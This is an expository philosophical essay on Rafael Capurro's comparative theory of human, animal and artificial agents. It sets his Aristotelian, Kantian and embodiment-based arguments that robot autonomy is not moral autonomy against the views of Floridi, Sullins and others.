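# Rafael Capurro's comparative theory of human, animal and artificial agents

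## Why Capurro compares kinds of agents

A comparative theory of agents describes what human beings, other living things and machines have in common when they act, and how they differ. Rafael Capurro, a philosopher and a founder of information ethics (the ethics of how people produce, store and exchange information), sketched such a theory in *Toward a Comparative Theory of Agents* (2012), published in the journal *AI & Society*. The paper starts with Aristotle and Kant, turns to robots and artificial organisms, and ends with the human body as people live in it. Capurro holds that machines act autonomously only in a borrowed sense of the word.

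An agent, in the widest sense, is something that acts or is the source of a change. A dog, a surgeon and a thermostat that switches on a boiler are all agents in this sense. A patient is anything that an agent acts on or can change, not only a sick person. The thermostat is both an agent and a patient, because cold air acts on it before it acts on the boiler. Capurro, following Aristotle, counts every agent as a patient too, except a divine first mover that nothing else moves. A moral agent is an agent that can judge right and wrong and that others can hold responsible for what it does. A dog that bites a postman is an agent but not a moral agent, so people hold its owner responsible.

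Capurro came to these questions from documentation, the craft of organising scientific literature so that other people can find it. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligences*, Capurro (2020) recalls taking up a research post in that field in Germany in 1971 and getting his practical training at a nuclear documentation centre in Karlsruhe. In his postdoctoral thesis, *Hermeneutics of Specialized Information* (1986), he applied hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation and understanding, to people who store and retrieve information by computer. In a talk at the German Congress of Philosophy a year later, he followed Hubert Dreyfus, the American critic of early AI, in arguing that AI rests on explicit formal rules, while humans understand things as embodied beings who share a world with other people and can go beyond the situation they are in. His description of AI suits the systems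 of the 1980s but fits systems that learn from data rather badly. His account of human understanding does not depend on that description, and the later paper's argument rests on this account.

Capurro told Weng (2017), in *Quest for Roboethics*, that he taught information management and information ethics at Stuttgart Media University from 1986 until 2009. He founded the International Center for Information Ethics in 1999. He began working on robots through two European Union research projects. ETHICBOTS (2005–2008) examined cases such as unmanned combat aircraft, surgical robots, robot companions and machines that learn. ETICA, which started in 2009, covered eleven emerging technologies, and Capurro wrote its ethical evaluation with Michael Nagenborg. They listed human dignity first among the issues for AI because they saw a conflict between visions of "artificial persons" with rights and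 the Union's emphasis on human rights. Their second concern was that talk of machine autonomy raises questions about human autonomy and responsibility. The paper on agents dates from the same years and raises both concerns.

Capurro presented the first version of this ten-page paper in Brussels on 16 January 2009, at a conference on computers, privacy and data protection. His panel was about autonomic computing, meaning computer systems that manage themselves with little deliberate human intervention. A Spanish translation followed in 2010, and a talk in Karlsruhe in 2011 at a symposium on biological metaphors for autonomous systems. *AI & Society* published the English text in 2012, and a collection on evolutionary robotics reprinted it in 2015. In June 2015 Capurro gave it as a keynote in Vienna. The new title, *Agents, Patients and Robots. About Roboethics*, was closer to robotics, but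 Capurro (2015) kept the journal article's abstract almost word for word. The paper's remarks about what machines can do therefore date from around 2009, and readers need to judge them with that in mind.

### Kang's question about patents

Mireille Hildebrandt and Antoinette Rouvroy, who hosted the Brussels panel, edited a book on its theme, *Law, human agency and autonomic computing* (2011). They argue that ideas modern legal systems rely on, such as agency, intention and personhood, become too fragile to define a human subject once artificial systems need less deliberate direction from people. They also raise the possibility that human beings never were "human" in the sense that the law assumes.

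Capurro presents his paper as an answer to questions that the legal scholar Hyo Yoon Kang raises in her chapter of the book. Kang studies patents, and her doctoral thesis, *Processes of individuation and multiplicity* (Kang, 2006), had already dealt with the human person in patent law on genetic material and genetic information. Under orthodox legal doctrine, nobody can own a human being. But inventors seek patents on things they derive from human genes, and a gene sequence can be stored in a database as a string of letters, outside anyone's body. The law therefore needs an account of the person on which owning the sequence does not amount to owning a piece of someone.

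In the passage Capurro quotes from her chapter, Kang writes that patent law moves human subjectivity out of the body into a "disembodied realm", which it treats as sacred and calls human dignity. This protects the person from being owned, but it also cuts them off from what Kang calls the singular experience of embodiment, the life that someone leads as this body, at this time and among these people. She proposes bringing embodiment into the language of patent law.

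Capurro had met a version of the problem in 2005, when he and the Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà drafted an opinion on electronic implants for the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission. They wrote that the law should treat any processing of data about an individual as something that concerns the person's whole body. Capurro accepts Kang's diagnosis and extends it back to Kant, who he thinks also separates the person from the body.

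He also thinks that two parties to the debate go wrong. Lawyers tend to respond dogmatically to new biotechnology, stressing personhood, dignity and the uniqueness of human moral action. Genetics and computing encourage the opposite view, that human beings are only what they share with other species or with digital computation. Capurro does not say so, but the case for a comparative theory follows fairly directly, since a comparison has to account for both the differences that lawyers see and the likenesses that reductionists see.

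The word "agent" has the same problem. Capurro complains that people use it in an "inflationary" and indiscriminate way. He is harsher about theories of agents that ignore the philosophical tradition, calling them "mostly superficial and fruitless" and adding that their supposedly new questions are often old ones. This criticism is stronger than the paper can support, since it names no theory that fails in this way. A software engineer can define an agent as a program that takes inputs and chooses outputs, and can work with that definition perfectly well without having read Aristotle's *Metaphysics*. The complaint has more force when using the word has consequences. If calling a program an agent makes people more willing to blame it, grant it rights, or excuse the firm that built it, then it matters which sense of "agent" they have in mind.

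*Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a report on a symposium in May 2026, opens with the observation that people increasingly describe machines as multimodal, autonomous or conversational agents.

### Gods, animals, machines and one cat

Capurro's method of understanding humans by comparing them with something else is older than computers. For much of history, people placed themselves between the animals and the gods. Capurro (1995), in *On Artificiality*, suggests that secular societies left the upper place empty and that the idea of a "super AI" has filled it. He calls this a new form of gnosis, after the ancient religious teachings that promised the spirit an escape from matter. People had already been comparing themselves with machines for some time. In his memoir, Capurro quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who observed in 1948 that every age uses its own technology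 to imitate living things: a clay golem in the days of magic, clockwork in the time of Newton, a heat engine in the nineteenth century. Such a comparison can reveal as much about the age as about human beings, which is one reason to look at several.

Capurro worked out his comparison with angels most fully. He traces it partly to 1988, when the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe lectured at the World Congress of Philosophy in Brighton. As he remembers it, she argued that human intelligence rests on the capacity to learn a language, and that each of us learns language from others. To stop the regress, she concluded, one or more intelligences must have made language without receiving it from anyone, and this is what everybody calls God. When they argued about it afterwards, she asked him, "Why God? Haven't you ever heard about angels?"

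A comparison needs a third thing that both sides share, the *tertium comparationis*. The theologian Karl Rahner, whose book *Geist in Welt* (*Spirit in the World*) interprets a passage of Thomas Aquinas, held that human knowledge cannot be compared with God's, because God's is completely different. It can be compared with the knowledge of angels. In Christian doctrine angels, like humans, are creatures that know things, but they know them in a different way. To understand what a horse is, a person has to meet horses through the senses, abstract from them the form that makes them horses, and then go back to sensory images to think with that form. Aquinas called this last step *conversio ad phantasmata*, a turning to the images. Angels have no bodies and do not take this step.

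The comparison with angels shows that human knowing has to keep going back to the senses. Following it doesn't require belief in angels, because Capurro treats it as a thought experiment in which he imagines knowing without a body and considers what is missing.

In "Ein Grinsen ohne Katze" ("A Grin without a Cat", 1993), Capurro put artificial intelligence in the angel's place. Philosophers were then arguing about "strong" AI, which he describes as a dispute over how far intelligence can be separated from its biological basis and become a product of programming. If it can be separated completely, software is a sort of angel, a mind for which a body is inessential. The title refers to the grin that remains after the cat vanishes in Lewis Carroll's story about Alice. Capurro answers the strong thesis by arguing that natural intelligence is bound up with its embodiment, so a different material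 makes a difference. He thinks people should be interested in what changes when intelligence works in another medium. He regards the steady approach to human intelligence as a goal that nobody will reach.

He also borrows a line from Pascal, that whoever wants to act the angel acts the beast. The French verb *faire* means "make" as well as "act", so the line can double as a warning to people who want to build an angel. (Pascal did not intend this, as Capurro admits.)

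Doctrine defines angels as lacking senses, so no one could discover that they have them. Computers, by contrast, use electricity and wear out, and Capurro himself insists in the memoir that artificial intelligences are open to accidents because they are material things. The angel's real counterpart is therefore a theory about AI, which holds that only the program matters and the hardware does not. The comparison between angels and computers works well against that theory. It is much weaker against an engineer who agrees that hardware matters and builds a machine with cameras and arms, because it cannot settle whether such a machine would understand anything.

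In *From Angels to Artificial Agents*, Haselager also treats AI as a mirror for human beings, but distinguishes the two differently than Capurro does. Haselager holds that AI systems reason, learn and remember at a high level but have neither understanding nor feeling. Haselager assumes this from the start, and a reader who doubts it will draw a different conclusion from the comparison.

By the time of the Brussels panel, Capurro had changed the basis of his comparison from knowing to acting. This was shrewd, whether or not he intended it to be, because he could now compare humans with machines without assuming that machines know anything. He had to assume only that machines bring about changes, which hardly anyone denies.

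The result is still an essay. It reports no experiments and uses two philosophers to represent the whole tradition, so its claims have to be judged as interpretations of texts and as arguments. Capurro says that his analysis of Aristotle is "by far, not enough", since it leaves out essential parts of the *Physics*, the *Poetics* and the *Rhetoric*. The paper is also less systematic than its title suggests. Capurro writes that a typology of the new agents is "difficult" to give at such an early stage, and instead sorts them loosely into robots, hybrids, and organisms that synthetic biology builds or alters. The robots range from programs that exist only online to physical machines and (speculatively, in 2009) nanoscale ones. The hybrids combine technology with living bodies, as in people with implants. He quoted the same passage in full in the 2020 memoir, including its opening words about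 "today's early stage", and did not replace it with a finished typology.

Capurro unifies the paper by asking what moves each kind of agent. For animals and human beings, he takes the answer from Aristotle.

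## What makes something an agent: Aristotle, Kant and the living body

Aristotle's explanation of movement starts with a god rather than with animals. Anything that changes must first have the capacity to change, which Aristotle calls *dynamis* (potentiality). He calls the fulfilment of this capacity *energeia* (actuality). When fire heats cold water, the fire is the agent and the water is the patient. On Capurro's reading, a patient is something with a potentiality that an agent can develop. The fire is a patient too, since somebody had to light it. Aristotle thinks such chains need a source that is already fully actual, with no potentiality left to develop. This is the unmoved mover, whose only activity is to think about its own thinking. It moves other things by attracting them, as bread on a table makes a hungry man get up. Below it come the stars, steered by divine intelligences, though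 Capurro admits that this reading is controversial. Plants and animals take part in the eternal in the only way they can, by coming into being and passing away.

An animal repeats the pattern on a small scale. *On the Motion of Animals*, one of Aristotle's shorter treatises, reduces everything that moves a living creature to mind and desire, and holds that the thing it wants starts the movement. The bread moves the dog's appetite, and the appetite moves the dog. The dog must also have the bread in view, either through its senses or as an image. Aristotle, in *On the Soul*, therefore ties self-movement to appetite, and appetite to imagination. All animals have the kind of imagination that comes with sensation, but Aristotle reserves deliberative imagination for those that can calculate. (Capurro lists plants among the things that move from place to place, which Aristotle denies.)

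Human beings can also deliberate. Someone who wants the bread can still ask whether to eat it now or leave it for a guest. Capurro calls this reflective power over one's actions the autonomy of Aristotle's human agent, and says that people lose it when desire takes over the will completely. This autonomy can come and go. A man who keeps smoking after he has decided to stop has lost it, at least over smoking.

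In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle divides the activities people deliberate about into making (*poiesis*), whose end is something other than the making, and acting (*praxis*), where acting well is itself the end. A shipwright works for the sake of the ship. Someone who stands by a friend in trouble produces nothing, and the loyalty is part of the life that person is leading. Making requires *techne*, or skill, while acting requires *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about what makes a whole life good and not only about particular goods such as health or strength. For Aristotle, a carpenter who cuts a crooked joint on purpose is a better carpenter than one who does it by mistake, but doing wrong on purpose does not show greater practical wisdom.

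Capurro calls phronesis, or practical wisdom, "innate". He infers this from Aristotle's remark that people can forget what they have learned but not practical wisdom. The inference fits badly with a later chapter of the same book, where Aristotle observes that young people become good mathematicians but not practically wise, because practical wisdom requires experience, which takes time. If Aristotle is right, a being acquires phronesis only by living a certain kind of life.

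Artefacts come last in the order. Aristotle holds that a natural thing, such as an acorn, has the origin of its development in itself, whereas the origin of a made thing, such as a boat, is in its maker. Capurro concludes that the form of an artefact stays in the designer's mind, so the artefact has no goal of its own and is "incapable of praxis". This reasoning is sound for beds and boats but less secure for an organism designed in a laboratory, which feeds, grows and reproduces by itself even though its form began in somebody's mind.

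### The looms that weave by themselves

Aristotle imagined artefacts that work unaided. In *Politics*, he says that a household needs tools, some lifeless, such as a ship's rudder, and some living, such as the look-out man. He then imagines every tool doing its own work, obeying or anticipating what people want, like the statues of Daedalus or the tripods that Hephaestus made, which went to the gods' assembly of their own accord. If "the shuttle would weave and the plectrum touch the lyre without a hand", master builders would not need servants and masters would not need slaves.

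Capurro (2019), in *Ethical Issues of Humanoid-Human Interaction*, gives his own revised translation of this passage. He finds the idea of a society without masters and slaves utopian and, given its mythical setting, slightly ironical, but still provocative. He also reports that Karl Marx quoted the passage in *Capital* and replied that the ancients could not have foreseen the paradox of machinery, which could shorten working time but instead put all of the worker's time at the capitalist's disposal.

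Aristotle's thought experiment can replace a slave with a loom only because he already classes slaves as tools. He calls the slave a "living possession" who belongs wholly to the master, and adds that people use slaves and tame animals in much the same way, since both serve the needs of life with their bodies. He does not deny that slaves are human, but he claims that a natural slave can follow reasoning without possessing reason. Capurro puts this more gently, describing the difference between master and slave as a *de facto* one based on ownership and stressing that for Aristotle not everyone is a master or a slave by nature. Aristotle does concede this, and he allows that critics of slavery are partly right, above all about prisoners of war. But he also concludes that some people are slaves by nature and that slavery is good for them. Capurro cites an opposing view from the Greek sophist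 Alcidamas, who said that God left everyone free and that nature made nobody a slave.

Aristotle's classification of slaves as tools is cruel, and it also creates a problem for a theory of agents. An enslaved woman deliberates, has friends and enemies, and leads a life that can go well or badly, which is all that praxis requires. Aristotle's class of tools includes people who are plainly capable of praxis because it sorts them by who uses whom. Calling something a tool therefore cannot prove that it has no ends of its own. To show that artefacts have none, Capurro has to rely on his separate argument about form and the designer's mind.

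Capurro writes that production is the kind of action proper to tools, slaves included, and leaves praxis to the master. But Aristotle calls the slave a "minister of action", because the slave helps the master to live, and living is action (praxis), not production. He contrasts a shuttle, which produces cloth, with a garment or a bed, which people simply use. A slave who dresses his master every morning is serving praxis, though in Aristotle's household that praxis is only the master's. Master and slave differ more in whose life the work is for than in the kind of work they do.

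### Kant and the end in itself

Kant rejects the idea that a person can be a living tool. He holds that a human being, as a natural being, is subject to the laws of nature, which determine what she does. As a "noumenal" being, meaning one considered apart from how she appears to the senses, she is free, and the moral law that binds her comes from her own reason. She has no price, because nothing is equivalent to her and could be accepted in exchange. Kant calls this worth dignity, and because of it no one may use her merely as a means. As Capurro sets out, Kant therefore lets people own material things and another person's promise to do a particular job, but never the other person. People do not own even their own bodies, although each is their own master.

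Kant bases dignity on autonomy, the capacity of a rational being to give itself the moral law. This holds for "every kind of intellectual nature", in the words Capurro quotes, so dignity does not depend on belonging to our species. Kant leaves room for rational beings of which we can know nothing. He also distinguishes a natural being that happens to be able to reason (*vernünftiges Naturwesen*) from a being of reason (*Vernunftwesen*), which is answerable to itself as an end, and he holds that humans are both. Capurro concludes that Kant's account is centred on reason and only appears to be centred on human beings.

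From here he reaches his strongest claim about artificial agents. No finite maker, he holds, can produce an end in itself, and the idea of doing so is "a contradiction". Capurro gets there in a few sentences. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. An end in itself is a being with Kantian autonomy.
2. Autonomy requires freedom, in the sense that the being's action starts with the being and is not just the effect of earlier natural causes.
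3. Nothing is free in this sense because of its natural properties, such as its material, its structure or its behaviour.
4. A finite maker can give a product only natural properties, since all it can do is rearrange what it finds in nature.
5. So no finite maker can give a product the freedom that would make it an end in itself.

Capurro leaves the premise about finite makers mostly implicit. He hints at it with *intellectus ectypus*, Kant's term for a derivative intellect like ours, as opposed to a divine, original one.

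Capurro says that, on Kant's terms, one can imagine artificial organisms and mechanical agents with theoretical intelligence. He denies only that they could be morally free, because whatever moves them remains within nature. Nothing a machine does, however good it becomes at mathematics, would therefore be evidence against this reading of Kant. An awkward consequence is that no observation can detect freedom in a human being either.

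Human procreation tests the argument that an engineer cannot make an end in itself. Parents are also finite makers, and they start a child by a physical process with materials they did not invent. If the argument holds for engineers, it seems to hold for parents too, yet Kant is certain that children are persons. In section 28 of the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), he agrees that we cannot conceive how a merely physical process could produce a free being, but concludes that, for practical purposes, we should regard procreation as bringing a person into the world without that person's consent. The parents therefore owe the child care and, as far as they can manage it, contentment with the condition they have put it in. They may not regard the child as a thing of their own making, or destroy it as if it were their property.

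Puls (2016), in *Kant's Justification of Parental Duties*, reads the duty to make the child happy as an ad hoc attempt to compensate for parental guilt, since the parents created a person, and with her a need for happiness, on their own initiative. If this is right, the obligation comes from bringing someone into existence. Capurro, by contrast, argues that we have no responsibility towards artificial beings as moral agents, because we could not make them free.

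A note that Kant attached to the same passage makes the word "contradiction" harder to justify. Kant admits that we cannot understand how even God could create free beings, since the act of creating them would seem to fix everything they did afterwards. But he argues that the idea contains no contradiction unless we apply the rule that causes come before their effects to something outside time. Kant is defending divine creation and Capurro is talking about finite makers, so the two don't directly conflict. Still, Kant says only that we cannot conceive how parents create a free being, which is weaker than saying that it cannot happen.

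A defender of Capurro can reply that parents don't make a child's freedom, but only bring about the occasion on which a free being enters the world. This avoids the implication that children lack freedom, but an engineer could likewise say that he built the body and cannot tell what came with it. The argument supports only the narrower claim that nobody can manufacture freedom to a design or check afterwards that it is there. This seriously limits what a maker may claim, but it does not establish that everything people make lacks freedom. Kant's discussion of parents also offers no test for a being whose status is in doubt, because he takes it for granted that a child is a person.

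### A shepherd, a sheepdog and a loom

Aristotle would say that desire and deliberation move a shepherd, who wants to live well and works out which pasture to use first. The goal is his own unless he is a slave, in which case his master owns him and his work serves his master's life. Kant would say that the shepherd has inclinations like any natural being but can also act from the moral law, and that he is an end in himself regardless of who pays him. On this view, a farmer can own only the shepherd's promise to mind the flock until autumn.

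A sheepdog sees a ewe straying, wants to head her off, and runs. For Aristotle, this movement starts in the dog and aims at something the dog wants, although the shepherd uses it for his own purposes. Aristotle accepts that people may own the dog, and even thinks that tame animals are better off under human rule because it keeps them safe. For Kant, natural causes account for everything the dog does. The dog has what he calls a price, meaning that something equivalent can replace it, and in the *Doctrine of Right* he accepts that people may use and even destroy the animals they own.

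A motor and a program move the loom, the cloth serves whoever ordered it, and Aristotle and Kant would both let anyone own the machine. They disagree about the human being and the dog. Aristotle's order allows a human being to be classed as a tool. Kant rules this out by dividing everything into persons and things, but his division makes the dog a thing, like the loom. Anyone who finds both results wrong has a reason to look for another foundation.

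### Embodiment as a "weaker" foundation

Capurro's own reason for moving on from Aristotle and Kant is that new artificial and living agents, he argues, blur the boundaries between the human, the natural and the artificial, and so "weaken" both philosophers' metaphysics. He takes the word from the Italian philosopher Gianni Vattimo, one of whose books he translated into German. Weakening a theory in this sense means continuing to learn from it while giving up the idea that it identifies the ultimate ground of things.

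This argument is rather quick. An organism can be hard to classify without casting doubt on noumenal freedom, and a Kantian who holds that no product can be free will not see any blurring. A better reason to look for an alternative is that many readers no longer believe in an unmoved mover or a noumenal world, so an ethics that rests on either will not persuade them. Capurro seems to have this in mind when he calls his alternative perhaps "today more plausible".

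Capurro doesn't want technology to supply the next metaphysics, either. He observes that people increasingly think they understand a thing once they can treat it as digital, and he adapts Bishop Berkeley's "to be is to be perceived" into "to be is to be digital". He accepts this as one perspective among others, but thinks people go wrong when they take it for the only true one. He sees a similar danger in transhumanism, the movement to take humanity beyond its biological limits.

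Capurro offers embodiment instead. German distinguishes *Körper*, the body as a physical object, from *Leib*, the body as someone lives in it. An X-ray of a man with a bad back shows his *Körper*, but he experiences his *Leib* when he cannot lift his daughter. Capurro follows Martin Heidegger, for whom a person is already in the world, among things and other people, rather than a mind inside a body looking out at it. A person lives in what has been and what could be as well as in the present. The lived body is also opaque, and illness can confine someone to the here and now. Capurro answers Kang's question about patents by suggesting that the singular life of a body, rather than an intellectual substance or a noumenal self, may be what resists ownership. He proposes our bodily existence "in a common world together with natural and artificial beings" as a basis for care, and for respect towards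 human and non-human agents.

The basis is also weaker in practice. Kant's line yields a rule that nobody may own a person, while Capurro concedes that embodiment is harder to turn into clear limits on ownership and patents. The argument also lacks a step showing why sharing a world with something gives anyone a reason to respect it. Kant could answer that the other being gives itself the moral law. Capurro's nearest equivalent is that we are always "beyond what we are and what we produce", and that this gives us a self-esteem we should not trade for any product. That may be a good reason for human beings to respect themselves, but he does not explain how it extends to a sheep.

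Kant held that all human beings originally possess the earth in common. Capurro reverses this with the phrase "Nature owns us", meaning that nature originally owns all living things, including artificial ones. Even an organism designed in a laboratory is partly a work of nature and shares in a common life (*zoe*). Capurro infers that no clear line separates the living things that people may patent from those they may not, and he leaves the decision to ethical and legal judgement.

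Kant would have objected to Capurro's wording, because he treats ownership as a relation between persons. A field is mine because other people have a duty to keep off it, and Kant dismisses as an illusion the idea that things can have obligations. Nature cannot exclude anyone or consent to a sale. Capurro's phrase makes better sense as a reminder that every inventor of an organism starts from living material that nobody invented, which is a fair point against sweeping patents. But this point applies equally to a smallpox virus and a sheepdog, so we cannot use it to decide which of them deserves respect.

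A comparative theory of agents needs some account of what animals can do, but Capurro's paper contains almost none. He grants that animals perceive and desire, then uses them mainly to show what humans have in addition. Aristotle was more curious about them. He reasons that even creatures with no sense but touch feel pleasure and pain, so they must have desire, and perhaps an indefinite kind of imagination. In the *Ethics*, he says that the lower animals have "no share in action", yet a few chapters later he reports that people credit some of them with practical wisdom (phronesis) because they show foresight about their own lives. He may only be recording a loose way of talking, but Capurro should have discussed the passage, since phronesis is supposed to be what sets human agents apart.

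The omission weakens his comparison of animals with both humans and robots. His view that only humans reflect on how to live rests on ancient zoology that he does not check. He says that nothing in robotics compares even with "much less complex natural beings", but he does not name any such being or describe what it can do. A dog and an oyster both have living bodies in the common world, so his ethics of embodiment gives us no way to decide whether we owe more to the dog, which depends on what each of them can feel, want and foresee.

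## Why a robot's autonomy is not moral autonomy

Capurro takes Aristotle's question of what moves an animal and asks it about robots. He answers that a robot is usually moved by a battery and a program designed for fairly well-defined situations and goals. When engineers call some of these machines autonomous, Capurro explains, they mean that the machine does what its programmer wants, including learning what the programmer wants it to learn, without a direct connection to the programmer. A vacuum cleaner that finds its own way round a sofa is autonomous in this sense, while a surgical robot that a doctor steers from the next room is not. For Kant, autonomy meant giving oneself a moral law, which neither machine does.

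Capurro gives several arguments for distinguishing a robot's autonomy from moral autonomy. They vary in quality, and some have held up much better than others.

### Words borrowed from people

Capurro argues that "autonomy", "learning" and "decision" are analogies when people apply them to machines. The words come from human agents, and they lose their historical, political, social, bodily and existential aspects in the transfer. Aristotle's example of such an analogy is "healthy", which describes a person in the full sense but a diet only because it helps to make a person healthy. Something similar happens when a bank's program "decides" to refuse a loan. A loan officer who refuses one answers to a manager, may meet the applicant again, and may lose sleep over it. The program produces a score, which people call a decision because it replaces the one a loan officer would have made.

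In his 2019 chapter, Capurro explains how this happens using the work of Massimo Negrotti, an Italian theorist of the artificial. Anyone who builds an artificial version of a natural thing has to choose the level at which to observe the original and which performance to treat as essential. The bank's programmers chose the sorting of applicants and left out the bad night's sleep. Negrotti adds, though Capurro makes less of this, that the artificial thing soon shows features the original lacks. The bank's program, for example, can sort a million applicants in a morning.

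The argument suits some words better than others. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, define learning as noticing when an outcome differs from what the system expected, and revising the expectation. A chess program does this, so we can say that it learns without using an analogy. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees: representing the surroundings, having goals, attaching expected values to the available actions, choosing among them, planning, learning, and doing all this more or less without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and settles on a reef has these capacities only to a low degree, as does a robotic vacuum cleaner, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent. They treat self-reflection and regulating oneself by norms as further capacities, found in more sophisticated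 agents. Capurro's case has to rest on these further capacities, since he can grant robots the other seven without conceding anything about morality.

According to an article on AIhub, Kant's concept of autonomy and the engineers' concept are incompatible in kind. Calling them analogous is milder and probably better. In both senses, an agent acts without someone else directing each step, which is why people easily confuse them.

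### Following a rule and questioning it

In Capurro's usage, morality is the customs and norms that people live by, and ethics is critical reflection on them. A programmer can put a moral code into a robot, but Capurro calls the result a "mimicry" of morality and of practical wisdom. Suppose a hospital programs a care robot never to disclose a diagnosis to relatives. A patient collapses at home, and his daughter asks the robot for his diagnosis so that she can tell the ambulance crew. The robot follows the rule and does not tell her. A nurse could ask whether the rule was meant for this case, and whether the hospital should have it at all.

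Capurro told Weng that "machine ethics" is an oxymoron if it means reflection by machines. Ethics, he says, is the reflection of members of human society on the customs of their life together. When a machine with fixed rules encounters a situation that nobody foresaw, the dilemma belongs to the people who set the rules. In *The Quest for Roboethics*, Capurro (2011) distinguishes thinking ethically about robots from trying to make robots think ethically, and complains that debates about "moral machines" sometimes blur the two.

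The charge of oxymoron proves less than it seems to. If only members of human society can do ethics, by definition, then a Martian who criticised Martian customs would not be doing ethics. Kant would have disagreed, since he extended autonomy to all rational beings. Capurro also told Weng that robots which reflect on who they are belong to science fiction. That suggests only that such robots do not exist, whereas an oxymoron describes something that cannot exist, so he needs to clarify which he means.

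He also assumes that a machine's rules are fixed. A large language model, a program that learns to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text, does not work from a list of rules, and it will write a competent attack on the hospital's disclosure policy for anyone who asks. If questioning the rules just means producing such sentences, it no longer separates people from machines, so Capurro needs to distinguish producing the text of a criticism from actually criticizing.

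Capurro's 2019 chapter distinguishes between a who and a what. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote that people disclose who they are through what they say and do, whereas their talents and shortcomings are only what they are. For example, a reference letter lists what a candidate is, but her colleagues find out who she is when she admits a mistake that nobody would have traced to her. The Australian philosopher Michael Eldred calls this disclosure "interplay", in which people acknowledge one another or refuse to. Capurro adopts the term and holds that people have interplay with each other but only interaction with a humanoid robot. The robot is a "what-agent", whereas a "who-agent" can criticise her own rules of behaviour and the moral codes that people write for robots.

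Keshet (2026) reaches a similar view of language models in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, without using Arendt. Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that attributes its actions to itself and owns them as commitments. A language model computes probabilities for what might come next and then picks partly at random, a step called sampling. According to Keshet, this randomness does not make the output a choice, and nothing in the process makes it a commitment.

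The philosopher Grindrod argues that a model's words can refer to the world because of the way the model maps its internal states onto things outside it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) replies that, even if this is right, it leaves open whether the model does the mapping intentionally. The paper finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the kinds of agency people attribute to them.

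Commitment seems the right thing to look for, since it shows in conduct. A person with a commitment keeps to it even when doing so is to her disadvantage, and she can answer objections to it. Keshet's other reason, that probabilities fully characterise how a model operates, is less convincing, because a complete description of a person's neurons would not include commitments either.

### Agents without minds

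Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher when he and Capurro quarrelled, thinks that the search for a self is a mistake. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, ask three things of an agent:

- interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
- autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

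Floridi and Sanders count any agent that can cause good or evil as a moral agent, even if it has no free will, feelings or mental states. They call this "mind-less morality".

Whether something meets the criteria for agency depends on what Floridi calls the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to look at. His book *The Ethics of Information* illustrates this with a set of matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position on the board and contains coloured beads for the possible moves. An operator draws a bead at random and makes that move. If the boxes lose the game, the operator removes a bead for each move they made, and if they draw or win, the operator adds more. After enough games the boxes never lose. An observer who watches a whole series of games sees an agent, because the player's rules change, but one who can also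 see the beads and read the manual sees only a fixed procedure for moving beads.

On this account, a machine can stop being an agent when a person examines its inner workings. Floridi would answer that people choose a level of abstraction for a purpose, and that the purpose has to justify the choice. But anyone investigating why a machine hurt somebody would want to examine those workings, and at that level there may be no agent to hold to account.

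Floridi argues that software should count as a moral agent by imagining a human and a program on a hospital ward, both of which meet the three criteria. One kills a patient and the other cures her, and an observer who sees only the three criteria cannot tell which is the human. That may only mean that the observer should look at more than those criteria. Floridi also counts artificial agents as free, because they are not deterministic and could have acted differently had they chosen differently. The matchboxes could have yielded another bead, but it is hard to see who would have chosen it.

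Floridi claims less for machines than this vocabulary suggests. In his sense, an agent is *accountable* for something if it is the source of it, but is *responsible* only if it also has the right intentional states. Oedipus killed his father despite trying not to, so he is the source of the evil but not to blame for it. A search-and-rescue dog is likewise the source of a good act but not responsible for it, because to the dog the search is a game. Floridi grants that blaming an artificial agent would be ridiculous, and would modify, isolate or delete it instead. He also defines moral goodness as staying within a threshold. A hospital thermostat is good if it keeps the patients' well-being within an agreed tolerance. Floridi accepts that human beings set that tolerance by ethical judgement, which strongly supports Capurro's position.

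He was not in a conceding mood himself. Capurro (2008), in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, objected that calling every agent that causes good or evil morally accountable would "dilute the concept of morality". Floridi's published reply went after a different claim in the article, that human beings are distinctively the beings who evaluate things. Animals evaluate food, partners and rivals all day long, he pointed out. Capurro answered that human beings can also become aware of themselves as evaluators, who have no price. (The exchange is bad-tempered, and each man appeals to what "every schoolboy knows".)

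Much of the disagreement between Capurro and Floridi is about the word "accountable". If it means only "the source of", Floridi's conclusion is nearly harmless. But Capurro has a point, because most people take "accountable" to mean "answerable", and that reading would help a firm shift the blame for a faulty product onto the product itself.

The American philosopher John Sullins builds on Floridi and Sanders but makes a stronger claim. In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins (2006) argues that a robot is a moral agent if it meets three conditions: nobody directly controls it, observers can explain its behaviour only by ascribing to it an intention to do good or harm, and they can make sense of that behaviour only by assuming that the robot has a responsibility to some other moral agent. Such a robot has rights as well as responsibilities, even if it is not a person and its beliefs are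 "merely apparent". His example is a robotic nurse that understands its role in a health care system, though he admits that nobody could buy one in 2006.

Two of Sullins's conditions concern what an observer needs to explain the robot. A visitor to the ward may need the word "intention" to explain what the robot does, while the engineer who built it does not, even though the robot is the same. Sullins replies that nobody can prove that human beings have intentions either. That is a good reason to accept imperfect evidence, but not to treat seeming to have an intention as equivalent to having one.

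### Whether the body can keep machines out

Capurro's position contains a conflict. In the 2012 paper, he uses Kant's division between free and natural beings to conclude that nobody could create a moral machine, but he ends the paper by saying that new artificial agents weaken that division. He also calls the moral autonomy of future machines "purely speculative, at least at this stage of technical evolution". The stage of technical evolution would not matter if a moral machine were a contradiction in terms.

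The 2008 article is more open. In it, Capurro bases human dignity on the interplay of people who value things and one another, and explicitly not on membership of Kant's noumenal world. He adds that this does not, in principle, rule out other natural or artificial entities joining the interplay. Perhaps the most charitable reading of the 2012 paper is that the impossibility it describes is Kant's claim, which Capurro is only reporting. His own exclusion of machines then has to rest on interplay and the lived body.

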